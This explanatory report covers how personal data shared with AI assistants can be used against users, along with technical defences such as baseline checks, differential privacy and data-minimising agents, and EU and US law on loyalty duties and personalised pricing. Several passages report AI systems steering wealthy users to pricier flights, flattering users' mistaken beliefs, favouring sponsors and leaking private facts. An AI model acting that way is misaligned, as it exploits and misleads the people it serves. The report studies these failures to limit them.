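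In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, 24% of those who had used AI companions said they had shared personal information such as their name, their location or a secret. The true share could be higher, because teenagers may not remember everything they have shared or may not think of it as personal.

Some people reveal more because they misunderstand what protects them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health. Some of them wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it does conversations with a licensed therapist. They also tended to take a chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that somebody was accountable for what it did with their information. Interviews with 21 people can't show how common these beliefs are.

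These studies all predate advertising in ChatGPT, so they can't show whether users understand the current terms. Cox suspects that most users don't know advertisers can target them by email address or phone number, but he didn't survey them. Someone who doesn't know that a remark can influence advertisements has no reason to look for the setting that prevents it.

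## Technical designs that limit the cost of disclosure

Privacy settings protect only the people who know about them. An assistant could also protect users by default. The most direct way is to compare each answer with the one it would give someone who had disclosed nothing.

### Checking an answer against the silent baseline

In one design, the assistant runs a request twice, once with the user's personal data and once without, and keeps the personalised result only if it scores better on the user's stated goal. If the goal is the lowest fare, and the personalised run finds a $601 ticket while the other finds a $91 one, the assistant keeps the $91 ticket. If the score measures the goal correctly and the second run has no access to the data, the result can't be worse by that goal than if the user had shared nothing. The check requires a second run, and it discards results that are better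 in some way the user didn't mention, such as a direct flight.

Many requests have no measurable result such as a fare, so someone has to judge which answer is better. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied a profile of themselves and questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They compared pairs of answers from the same model, one written with some of their stored details and one without. When the model had an ordinary instruction to use relevant details, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the details changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday requests.

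GPT-5.2 was a poor substitute for the users. In pairs where people had a strong preference, it chose the personalised answer 67.2% of the time, while the users chose it 45.0% of the time. It agreed with the user in 57.9% of these pairs, so a check that relied on it would have done little better than always ignoring personal data, which would have matched the user's preference in 55.0%. These figures also imply that in about 32% of these pairs, the check would have kept a personalised answer that the user considered much worse.

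The researchers then trained a scoring model on the users' judgements, and it predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time. That is close to the limit set by people's own consistency. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference. But the model's two most heavily weighted features were the number of headings and the relative length of the answers. An assistant trained to maximise this score might learn to write longer answers with more headings.

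The check fails if a company with a stake in the result controls the scoring. A booking service that earns more from the $601 ticket could score tickets on "overall value" instead of price. It could also score tickets honestly but inflate the baseline, by presenting a $650 ticket as what the search finds without personal data. Ordinary business metrics wouldn't reveal the problem. *TourMart* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI travel agents, notes that platforms usually test messages by whether travellers book. Steering someone to a poor match with a higher commission can raise bookings just as much as finding them a better match.

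The user, or someone with nothing to gain, therefore has to set the goal, run the baseline and compare the results. A few lines of ordinary software can compare fares. Developers can also run the check on groups of users, but they need a result for each group as well as the average. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) gives an example in which the best available personalised model predicts less accurately for one group than a generic model that ignores group membership.

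### Limiting one person's influence

A baseline check is impractical for a model trained on thousands of people's ratings, but differential privacy gives a guarantee in advance. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

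The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less any one person's data can change the probability of anything.

This leads to a weakened form of the participation constraint. Let $D$ include your data and $D'$ leave it out, and let $u \ge 0$ be your benefit from the outcome. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the probability that it exceeds $t$, added up over all levels $t$. Since the definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, each of these probabilities is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times what it would have been without your data. Therefore

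$$E[u(M(D))] = \int_0^\infty P[u(M(D)) > t]\,dt \ \ge\ e^{-\varepsilon} \int_0^\infty P[u(M(D')) > t]\,dt = e^{-\varepsilon} E[u(M(D'))]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 0.905, so taking part can lower your expected benefit by at most about 9.5%. If you could expect a $40 benefit from staying silent, you can expect at least $36 from taking part.

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, by McSherry and Talwar, shows that differential privacy also limits what people can gain by lying. If no single report can change the outcome much, nobody can gain much by misreporting, so the procedure is approximately strategyproof whatever people want. Roth's (2014) lecture notes for economists and computer scientists, *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, present differential privacy as a limit on the harm people suffer from having their data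 used.

The guarantee covers only harm caused by your own data, so it limits no-show failures but not other losses. If a shop learns from other customers that people in your neighbourhood will pay more, it may raise your price whether or not you shared your own data.

The limit also applies to gains, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, contributing your preferences can raise your expected benefit by at most about 10.5%. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by adding random noise, which makes a shared model less accurate, especially when few people contribute. Losses can also accumulate, since someone who takes part in ten such procedures has a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 1, which allows a loss of up to 63%. The same bound applies if ten friends all contribute to a single procedure.

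Standard differential privacy can't work for personal advice, because good advice has to depend on the person's own data. Suppose a recipe assistant suggests peanut noodles half the time to a user who hasn't mentioned an allergy. If its answers satisfied differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would still have to suggest them at least 45% of the time after the user disclosed a peanut allergy.

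Joint differential privacy removes this obstacle. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) is an early source for the idea, which applies to systems that give each person a separate output. Write $M_{-i}$ for the outputs that everyone except person $i$ receives. If $D$ and $D'$ differ only in person $i$'s data, the requirement is

$$P[M_{-i}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M_{-i}(D') \in S]$$

A navigation service could base your route entirely on your destination while ensuring that your destination barely affects the routes it gives other drivers. Even if all the other drivers compared their routes, they could learn very little about where you were going.

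Joint differential privacy doesn't limit what the system does to you with your own data. A travel agent could read your inbox, recommend the $601 seat and still satisfy the definition. When your agent negotiates with a seller's agent, it can tell the seller almost nothing that depends on you, not even your shoe size, if the definition counts the seller as one of the other people. Otherwise, the guarantee doesn't protect you from the seller.

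### Controlling what an agent uses and passes on

A purpose limit allows a system to use information for one task but not another. For example, ChatGPT's advertising settings let users allow stored memories to influence recipes but not advertisements. Priyanshu and colleagues argue for limiting how agents use data as well as what they can read, because blocking single attributes leaves other details that reveal wealth. Limits on use are hard to enforce within a language model, which processes everything in its input together. A stricter design therefore gives the agent only the data the task requires.

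*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) compared this design with several others in a simulated shop. Each user's message combined a request, such as cheap gardening gloves, with irrelevant private facts, such as the collapse of a pension fund. The shop's AI assistant asked about the user's circumstances, and in the harder version it recommended a suitable product only after hearing half of the requirements. For each user, the researchers created a twin with the same request but different private facts. Another model saw everything the shop saw and guessed whether the agent represented the user or the twin, so a success rate of 50% would mean that the shop had learned nothing about the private facts.

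| Defence | Twin correctly identified | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 89% | 62% |
| Only the data the task requires | 51% | 35% |
| Training on task success alone | 96% | 88% |
| Training on task success and on hiding which twin it is | 52% | 84% |

The instruction had almost no effect. Restricting the data protected the private facts, but the agent then failed nearly two-thirds of its tasks. The last method rewarded the agent for completing the task and penalised it whenever its behaviour helped a model tell the twins apart. This lowered task success by about 4 percentage points compared with training on the task alone.

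A filter that looks for specific private facts would have missed much of the leakage, because the agents often restated those facts in vaguer terms. For example, after one user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop that the customer was "going through a personal transition".

These results apply only to facts unrelated to the purchase. He and colleagues prove that no agent can hide what the task requires it to reveal, and a request for cheap gloves reveals that the customer wants to spend little. Taste and budget are often harder to separate than buying gloves and having a pension fund, as in the headphone test.

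Keeping information from a seller does little good if the agent works for the seller. Several researchers have therefore designed agents that run on the user's side. *InstructAgent* (2025) places an agent between a user and a platform's recommender system, so that the platform's ranking no longer reaches the user directly. In Sato's *AgentRecommender* (2026), an agent builds a recommender for the user from its own knowledge and research, without additional data. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), the agent sends a request to several platforms and makes a shortlist from their offers without revealing to them how the user decides.

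These designs make it harder for a platform to use someone's preferences for its own ends, but the user's agent presumably can't draw on what the platform has learned from millions of other customers. Running an agent on the user's side also doesn't guarantee that it will act in the user's interest. The agents that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users had no sponsor and no instruction to consider wealth.

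### Disguising the way a buyer shops

Even if an agent never describes its user to anyone, its questions and reactions to prices can reveal how much the user would pay. Alavi and Nozari propose three defences against this but have tested none of them.

An anonymising intermediary rewrites the user's description as a generic request before the shopping agent sees it. "A graduate student who studies on the bus" might become "wireless headphones with good noise cancellation". The shopping agent then has no persona to role-play, but it also can't decide anything that depends on the missing details, such as whether this user would accept a heavier pair to save $40. The intermediary still sees the full description, so the user has to trust it.

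Existing tests suggest that a partial disguise could hurt poorer buyers. When Alavi and Nozari removed all words about money from the student's description, the student's agent showed more interest in mid-priced headphones. The estimate of what the student would pay rose from $88 to $142, although the target was $50. When the agent had only a confidential budget, the estimates were too high for low budgets and too low for high ones. If sellers set prices by such estimates, anonymity would save money for people willing to pay a lot and make others look richer than they are.

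Profile rotation gives the user a different character in each session, which keeps a seller from building a consistent picture of them. The recommendations then fit the character rather than the user, so a student who appears as a business traveller this week may see mostly $400 headphones.

The third defence pools many buyers' requests, so no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. Each buyer gives up some individual treatment and may have to wait for others who want something similar. A seller can still raise the price for the whole group, as in Ichihashi's model of a common price.

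Agents could also hide the buyer's identity. *Private Again* (2026) describes an agent that combines private browsing, virtual payment cards, parcel lockers and temporary email addresses, all of which people already use separately. Anonymity can prevent discrimination, but it can also prevent anyone from proving that discrimination occurred, a drawback the paper's subtitle points to. Anonymous buyers would presumably also lose loyalty discounts.

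### Seller commitments that others can verify

A seller could also commit to a rule for using what it learns and prove that it followed the rule. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses this in a theoretical model where one AI agent sets the price and another decides whether to accept it.

Separate proofs could show what the seller authorised its agent to do, which kinds of data the agent used, and whether the declared pricing rule produced the offer, but none would show what the product is worth to the buyer. A proof can even hurt the buyer, because evidence that the seller honestly estimated a high value makes a high price look justified.

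Two sides can prove they followed the same fair rule and still not reach a sale, because their agents may estimate the product's value differently. Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of the product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on that share. The seller's agent estimates the value at $100 and asks for $80. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90 and will pay at most $72, so they don't trade.

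Verification can still help both sides by making defensive rules unnecessary. Xie gives a numerical example, with values multiplied here by 100, in which a product is worth $300 to the buyer with probability 30% and $100 otherwise. Each agent has an imperfect signal of the value. Without verification, the seller lets its agent charge high prices when the signal suggests a high value, and the buyer's agent insists on keeping at least 25% of the estimated value. With verification, the seller commits to prices low enough that the buyer always accepts, and the buyer's agent insists on only 5%.

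| | Without proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 76% | 100% |
| Buyer's average gain | $47 | $56 |
| Seller's average payoff | $85 | $110 |

Xie doesn't directly report the figures for sales and the buyer's gain, but they follow from his assumptions. The seller's payoff includes the value of a better relationship with the buyer, and the seller would pay up to about $24 per customer for the proof system. Xie chose the numbers to show that this outcome is possible, and nobody has tested the model with real buyers and sellers.

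Sellers may offer too little proof, because they don't count the effort it saves buyers, or too much, when its main effect is to justify higher prices. What they promise matters too, because in Ichihashi's model a promise to ignore personal data in pricing never helps shoppers.

To address no-show failures directly, a seller could promise that nobody pays more than a customer with a blank profile would pay at the same moment. The seller could prove this by running its committed pricing program twice for each offer, once with the customer's profile and once with a blank one. As with any baseline check, the seller could cheat by raising the price for blank profiles, so the proof would have to cover that price as well.

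This promise would preserve personal discounts, which a ban on personalised prices would remove. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which more than 60% of customers paid less under personalised prices than under the most profitable uniform price, although customers' total gain was an estimated 23% lower.

### Instructing and training models to use profiles well

Developers can also change how a model responds to a profile, most simply by giving it an instruction. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in language models, includes a strict instruction to use memories only when the model can't answer correctly without them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a similar but milder instruction raised the share of comparisons in which people preferred the personalised answer from 38.7% to 43.3%, while an instruction to personalise wherever possible lowered it to 34.6%.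 *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests more broadly whether models ignore, limit, update or use a memory when they should.

Changing what a system stores can work better than telling the model to be careful. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question in a new session. They counted how often an answer that was correct without memory changed to match the user's mistake. For moral questions, they used ones on which most people agree.

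The researchers traced much of the problem to how memory systems extract short notes from conversations. The notes often recorded the user's mistaken belief but left out the assistant's correction. The table shows three changes to Mem0, a widely used memory system, and how they affected its score on a separate test of recalling past conversations.

| Change to the memory system | Correct moral answers lost | Correct science answers lost | Recall score |
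|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't reduce recall, but they still left more than one in eight moral answers worse than at the silent baseline. Neither of the two better methods is ready for use yet. Summaries had no way to resolve contradictions, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated. The other method sometimes recorded the assistant's correction as the user's own opinion.

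Fewer studies address upselling based on a user's profile, but two have tested defences against biased recommendations more generally. One of them, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), found that further training on 50 examples made models far more resistant to bias than a defensive instruction did. The same technique could also make a model favour a sponsor.

The other defence, available to any user, is to ask first for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that in the sponsored-flight test, this request reduced the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The request reveals nothing about the user, and its only drawback is a longer answer. It would help less if the assistant left the better option out of the table.

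### One flight booking

Suppose a wealthy executive asks her assistant for the cheapest flight from Denver to Chicago on Tuesday. Her calendar shows a 2 p.m. meeting in Chicago, and her inbox contains her tax return. Three flights are available:

| Flight | Fare | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A, economy | $91 | 5 p.m. |
| B, economy | $128 | noon |
| C, business class | $601 | noon |

If the assistant knows nothing about the user, it picks option A and she misses the meeting. If it has access to everything, it may infer that she can afford option C. Option B would serve her best, and choosing it requires the assistant to use her calendar but not her finances.

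A purpose limit lets the assistant read Tuesday's calendar entries but no emails. It takes one fact from the calendar, that she has to arrive by 1 p.m. Before it searches, it writes down the goal of finding the lowest fare that gets her there on time, because an assistant that sees the flights first could adjust the goal to suit C.

The assistant then searches two booking sites in private sessions, giving only the route and the date. It withholds the deadline because a site might take it as a sign that she would pay more. It asks for every flight in a table and removes the late ones itself. A short program, not the language model, then picks the lowest remaining fare. The program picks B, which is cheaper than C. The silent choice, A, was removed because it arrives too late. A $200 limit would also have excluded C, but the assistant doesn't need to send that number to anyone.

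She stops being anonymous at checkout because the airline needs her name. If the fare then rises above $128, the assistant repeats the anonymous search to see whether the price has gone up for everyone. A verified promise that the fare doesn't depend on the passenger's identity would make this second search unnecessary. Differential privacy could limit how much her purchase affects the site's later forecasts and prices, but it plays no part in choosing her flight.

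These precautions wouldn't help if both sites hid B because it paid no commission. The assistant would then choose C, but so would any other traveller with the same deadline, whatever they had disclosed about their wealth.

Searching anonymously can also make her miss a discount. Suppose B charges $35 for a suitcase, while another flight that arrives on time costs $150 and carries suitcases free for members of the airline's loyalty scheme. If she is a member and has a suitcase, the second flight is $13 cheaper. An anonymous search won't show this benefit, so the assistant needs information about her membership and has to include the benefit when it compares the totals.

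## Laws and duties of loyalty

Hiding information from sellers protects a buyer, but it can make her miss a discount or a better match. The law protects people differently, by restricting what recipients can do with the information. For instance, people can tell a doctor about their drug use because the doctor has to keep it confidential and is not allowed to profit from it.

Lawmakers can ban particular uses of people's information, require a company to tell people how it uses that information, or require it to act in people's interest. The duty to act in someone's interest is by far the oldest of these.

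### The duty that lawyers and doctors owe

A fiduciary is someone who owes another person a duty of loyalty, as lawyers and doctors do. Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that under the common law, anyone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, must "act loyally for the principal's benefit". According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), professional rules forbid self-dealing, restrict acting under a conflict of interest, and require professionals to disclose conflicts and remove them where possible.

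The duty is especially strict about information. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using what a client told them. The lawyer breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. The client therefore doesn't have to show what would have happened if they had stayed silent, which an individual can rarely find out.

Loyalty doesn't guarantee good advice. The agents that recommended expensive flights to wealthy users earned no commission, so a ban on self-dealing wouldn't have covered them. Lawyers and doctors owe a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty, and it covers honest mistakes that a competent professional would have avoided.

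### Information fiduciaries and the shareholder objection

In 2014, Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed similar duties for companies that hold personal data, and he developed the idea in a lecture (Balkin, 2015). *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that has "taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain" through a relationship. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) argues that digital companies should have these duties because people are vulnerable to them, since people depend on the companies and the companies use personal data to predict and control what people do.

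Balkin would place fewer duties on a social network than on a doctor. Users expect a free service to earn money from advertising, so he would allow advertising but forbid a company to win users' trust and then use their data against them.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with duties to shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders. Suppose a shopping assistant earns an extra $100 million a year by steering users towards expensive products. Loyalty to users would require the directors to give up that money, even though their duty to shareholders would seem to require them to keep it.

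Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with doctors. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on manipulating patients, but a company that sells targeted advertising earns more the better it can influence its users. Khan and Pozen fear that the fiduciary model would make lawmakers complacent about these companies' power and lead them to abandon stronger regulation too soon.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Balkin and Andrew Tuch reply that directors must keep a company within the law. A limit on pollution also reduces profits, but shareholders can't demand that directors break it. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

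This reply largely answers the legal objection if a legislature imposes the duty. The incentive remains, though, because a company that earns $100 million from steering still gains by breaching the duty if nobody notices. Courts have not imposed the duty on their own. *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, published by the LPE Project, noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary and argued that the idea was valuable as a model for legislation. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, writes that the proposal never took hold in law.

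### Proposals for AI agents

AI agents have revived the idea of a duty of loyalty, because an agent that books a flight acts for its user much more directly than a social network does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a company would breach the loyalty expected of a human agent if it gave its AI agent secret instructions that conflicted with the user's. Erickson (2026) proposes a similar standard for chatbot design in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*

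Existing law probably doesn't impose this duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that software can't owe a legal duty, and that users don't control developers directly enough to count as the developers' principals. They propose that Congress make developers and deployers fiduciaries for the tasks users delegate, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships, avoid steering users in ways that materially harm them, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. They would also need informed consent to use the data for anything beyond the user's instructions.

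*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* would apply the duty of loyalty to design choices as well. Developers could not put their interest in engagement or retention ahead of users' welfare. The duty could cover a company that kept a flattering model because people returned to it more often.

The most detailed proposal in Congress comes from Senator Mark Warner, who introduced it on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* sets several duties for agents that users authorise to act for them on large online platforms. An agent:

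- may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's instructions or reasonable expectations;
- may use personal data only for the delegated task, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale;
- must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- must keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

If a user asked for the cheapest fare and the agent answered with a $601 ticket, the agent would breach the first duty by ignoring the instruction, even if nobody earned a commission. A breach is less clear when the request is open, because it would depend on what the user could reasonably expect.

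Under the draft, people cannot waive these duties by contract or any form of consent. This protects those who don't read the terms, but it also prevents anyone from accepting advertising in return for a cheaper agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow that exchange with informed consent. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

The bill leaves several gaps. Its duties cover an agent's handling of purchases, accounts and content, so they probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that flattered someone about a business plan. They bind the agent but not a seller who works out a buyer's budget from the agent's behaviour. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't address agents that simply operate the user's browser, or settle who pays when an agent misunderstands a request and books an expensive hotel. *Senator Warner Makes a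 First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, in Tech Policy Press, notes that safeguards the plan depends on aren't yet in place.

The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

### The European Union's rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

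- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition resembles a baseline test, but its baseline is what the person would have decided without the manipulation, rather than without the disclosure. It therefore also protects people who disclosed nothing.

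A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not deception. The model that persuaded the customer short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund exploited her finances, but a court might not consider $270 a significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

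Companies that breach either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No published decision appears to have applied the bans to a shopping assistant or chatbot.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, with exemptions for small companies. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 26 requires platforms to label advertisements, identify who paid for them and explain the main reasons a user is seeing them. It also bans targeting advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. Article 28 bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

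Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one recommendation option that isn't based on profiling. Article 38 therefore gives users of these services a legal right to something close to the silent baseline.

An Amsterdam court enforced that right against Meta in October 2025, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued. Facebook and Instagram had returned users who chose the alternative feed to the profiled one, and the court ordered Meta to preserve their choice. Meta said it would appeal. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for the deceptive design of its blue verification badge. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

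It is less clear how the Act applies to chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, but a chatbot usually answers one person in private. A chatbot that searches the web may instead count as a search engine.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what any company can do with personal data. Its purpose limitation rule forbids companies from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. Suppose someone tells a budgeting assistant about their debts. To use this information to sell loan advertisements, the company needs valid consent or must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person.

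People also have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for it. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators have suggested that this could include a personalised price high enough to effectively exclude someone from a product. A somewhat higher fare probably wouldn't qualify.

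In October 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that a social network must limit which personal data it uses for targeted advertising and for how long. The same month, Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing members' behaviour for targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. The use of the data was itself the breach, as it is when a lawyer trades on a client's information, so the regulator didn't have to show that anyone had bought a worse product as a result.

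### American laws on personalised prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires most businesses that set individual prices with personal data to display this notice: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The act took effect on 10 November 2025. *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (Insurance Journal, 2025) lists exemptions for insurers, other regulated financial firms and some transport services that use location to price trips.

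The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the notice was compelled speech and that such pricing saves customers money. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, according to Law360's page on *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). The federation appealed, and in February EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the law.

The notice doesn't state what a customer with a blank profile would pay. Customers see the same wording whether their data raised or lowered their price, so they can't tell whether they should have withheld that data. Online sellers in the EU have had to give a similar warning about automated personalised prices since 2022.

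In June 2026, New York's legislature voted to replace the notice with a ban, the One Fair Price Act. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) compares the two:

| | Law in force | One Fair Price Act |
|---|---|---|
| Individual prices based on personal data | allowed with a notice | banned, with exceptions for genuine discounts |
| Prices an algorithm changes without personal data | no notice required | allowed with a notice |
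| Maximum penalty per violation | $1,000 | $5,000 at first, then $20,000 or the profit made, if greater |

Only the state attorney general could enforce the ban, because negotiators removed a provision that would have let customers sue. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. She had not signed it by mid-November, when Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that supporters feared she would weaken it.

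New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, and Seattle's mayor signed one in October. Smalley lists New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as states that already have similar bans, though these vary in scope. Maryland's covers food retailers and delivery services.

These bans apply to charging people different prices for the same product, so they wouldn't stop an agent from recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users, or a shop from showing expensive baby thermometers to new parents.

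The New York bill's exceptions for discounts may leave another way around it. The earlier seller, whose customers value a product at either $90 or $50, could charge everyone $90 and send a $40 coupon to customers whose profiles suggest the lower value. This would have the same effect as setting individual prices, and a court would have to decide whether the coupon was a genuine discount.

### Rules on advertising in chatbots

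Utah has one of the few American laws aimed directly at this problem, although it covers only mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, providers of these chatbots have had to label advertisements clearly. They also may not use what a user writes to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. A provider can still advertise to someone who describes their insomnia, but it has to choose the advertisement as if they hadn't mentioned it. The law requires the silent baseline for advertising but lets the chatbot use what the user wrote when giving advice.

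No comparable federal statute appears to exist. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing commercial connections that could affect how much people trust a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should apply to AI agents, but it is unclear whether the agency will enforce them that way. They cite FTC cases about AI from 2024, but these concerned exaggerated marketing, such as claims about an "AI lawyer", rather than steering.

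Some proposed warnings would give users even less information about conflicts of interest. In November 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn that their output might be inaccurate, as Clark (2026) reported in *Full list*. The warning would have been the same whether or not the assistant had a sponsor.

### Telling users, banning uses and imposing loyalty

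The table shows how far the main measures cover the three ways disclosure can harm people. It lists personalised pricing separately from other commercial steering.

| Measure | Persuasion | Sycophancy | Steering | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | banned if manipulative and significantly harmful | rarely covered | same test as persuasion | rarely covered |
| Digital Services Act | limits on deceptive design and targeted advertising | not directly covered | feed without profiling on the largest platforms | not covered |
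| GDPR | limits on which data companies can use | limits on data, but not on flattery | right to refuse use for direct marketing | limits on which data companies can use |
| New York's notice law | not covered | not covered | not covered | notice |
| One Fair Price Act (unsigned) | not covered | not covered | not covered | banned, except discounts |
| AI AGENT Act (pending) | ban on using personal data for advertising | probably not covered | banned if it harms users or defies instructions | doesn't bind sellers |

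Sycophancy is the least regulated way that sharing preferences with an AI system can harm a user. It often involves no sale, no sponsor and no use of data that the user would object to, since most people want an assistant to remember them. A broad duty of loyalty or care could cover it, but a court would first have to decide whether a user who asked for encouragement should have received criticism.

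The evidence for notices is weak. "Sponsored" labels changed few choices in the book experiment, and about half the participants in another test overlooked them. Notices can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

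Bans don't depend on users reading anything, but bans on personalised prices are too new to show results. Their effects would probably differ between customers. In the field experiment by Dubé and Misra, a ban would have raised the price for most customers but left customers as a whole better off. In Ichihashi's model, however, shoppers never benefit when a seller commits to one price for everyone.

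The best evidence for loyalty duties comes from human advisers. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied American brokers who sold variable annuities, a retirement investment. Brokers typically earned higher commissions on products that were worse for buyers. After the government proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, partly because insurers offered more low-expense ones. A federal court struck down the rule in 2018. Annuity fees are written down and easy to compare, so the duty may work less well for an AI assistant whose reasons for a recommendation nobody can see.

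### Who could detect a breach

Disloyalty is hard for users to notice because they see the hotel an agent booked but not the cheaper ones it passed over. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that each person's loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit, so private claims alone would not hold companies accountable.

Some of the known pricing cases were discovered because someone changed a single fact and compared prices. Smalley describes a San Francisco news site that found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when its reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who accused it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than inside the shop. A whistleblower reported that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

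Users can't replace years of conversations with an assistant as easily as they can change a browser's location. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, the research initiative Loyal Agents tests agents against legal duties in 47 prepared scenarios. It warns that the pass rates describe those scenarios and don't broadly validate an agent's behaviour. Kolt (2026) doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

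Regulators have more access than outsiders. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. New York City's consumer agency has also gained money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

Warner's draft requires providers to keep a record of an agent's actions. That record would help, but it wouldn't show what the agent would have done without the user's profile. To find that out, an investigator would have to run the request again with the profile removed, which would require the options the agent saw, the profile it used and the same version of the model. The draft doesn't require providers to preserve everything needed for that test.
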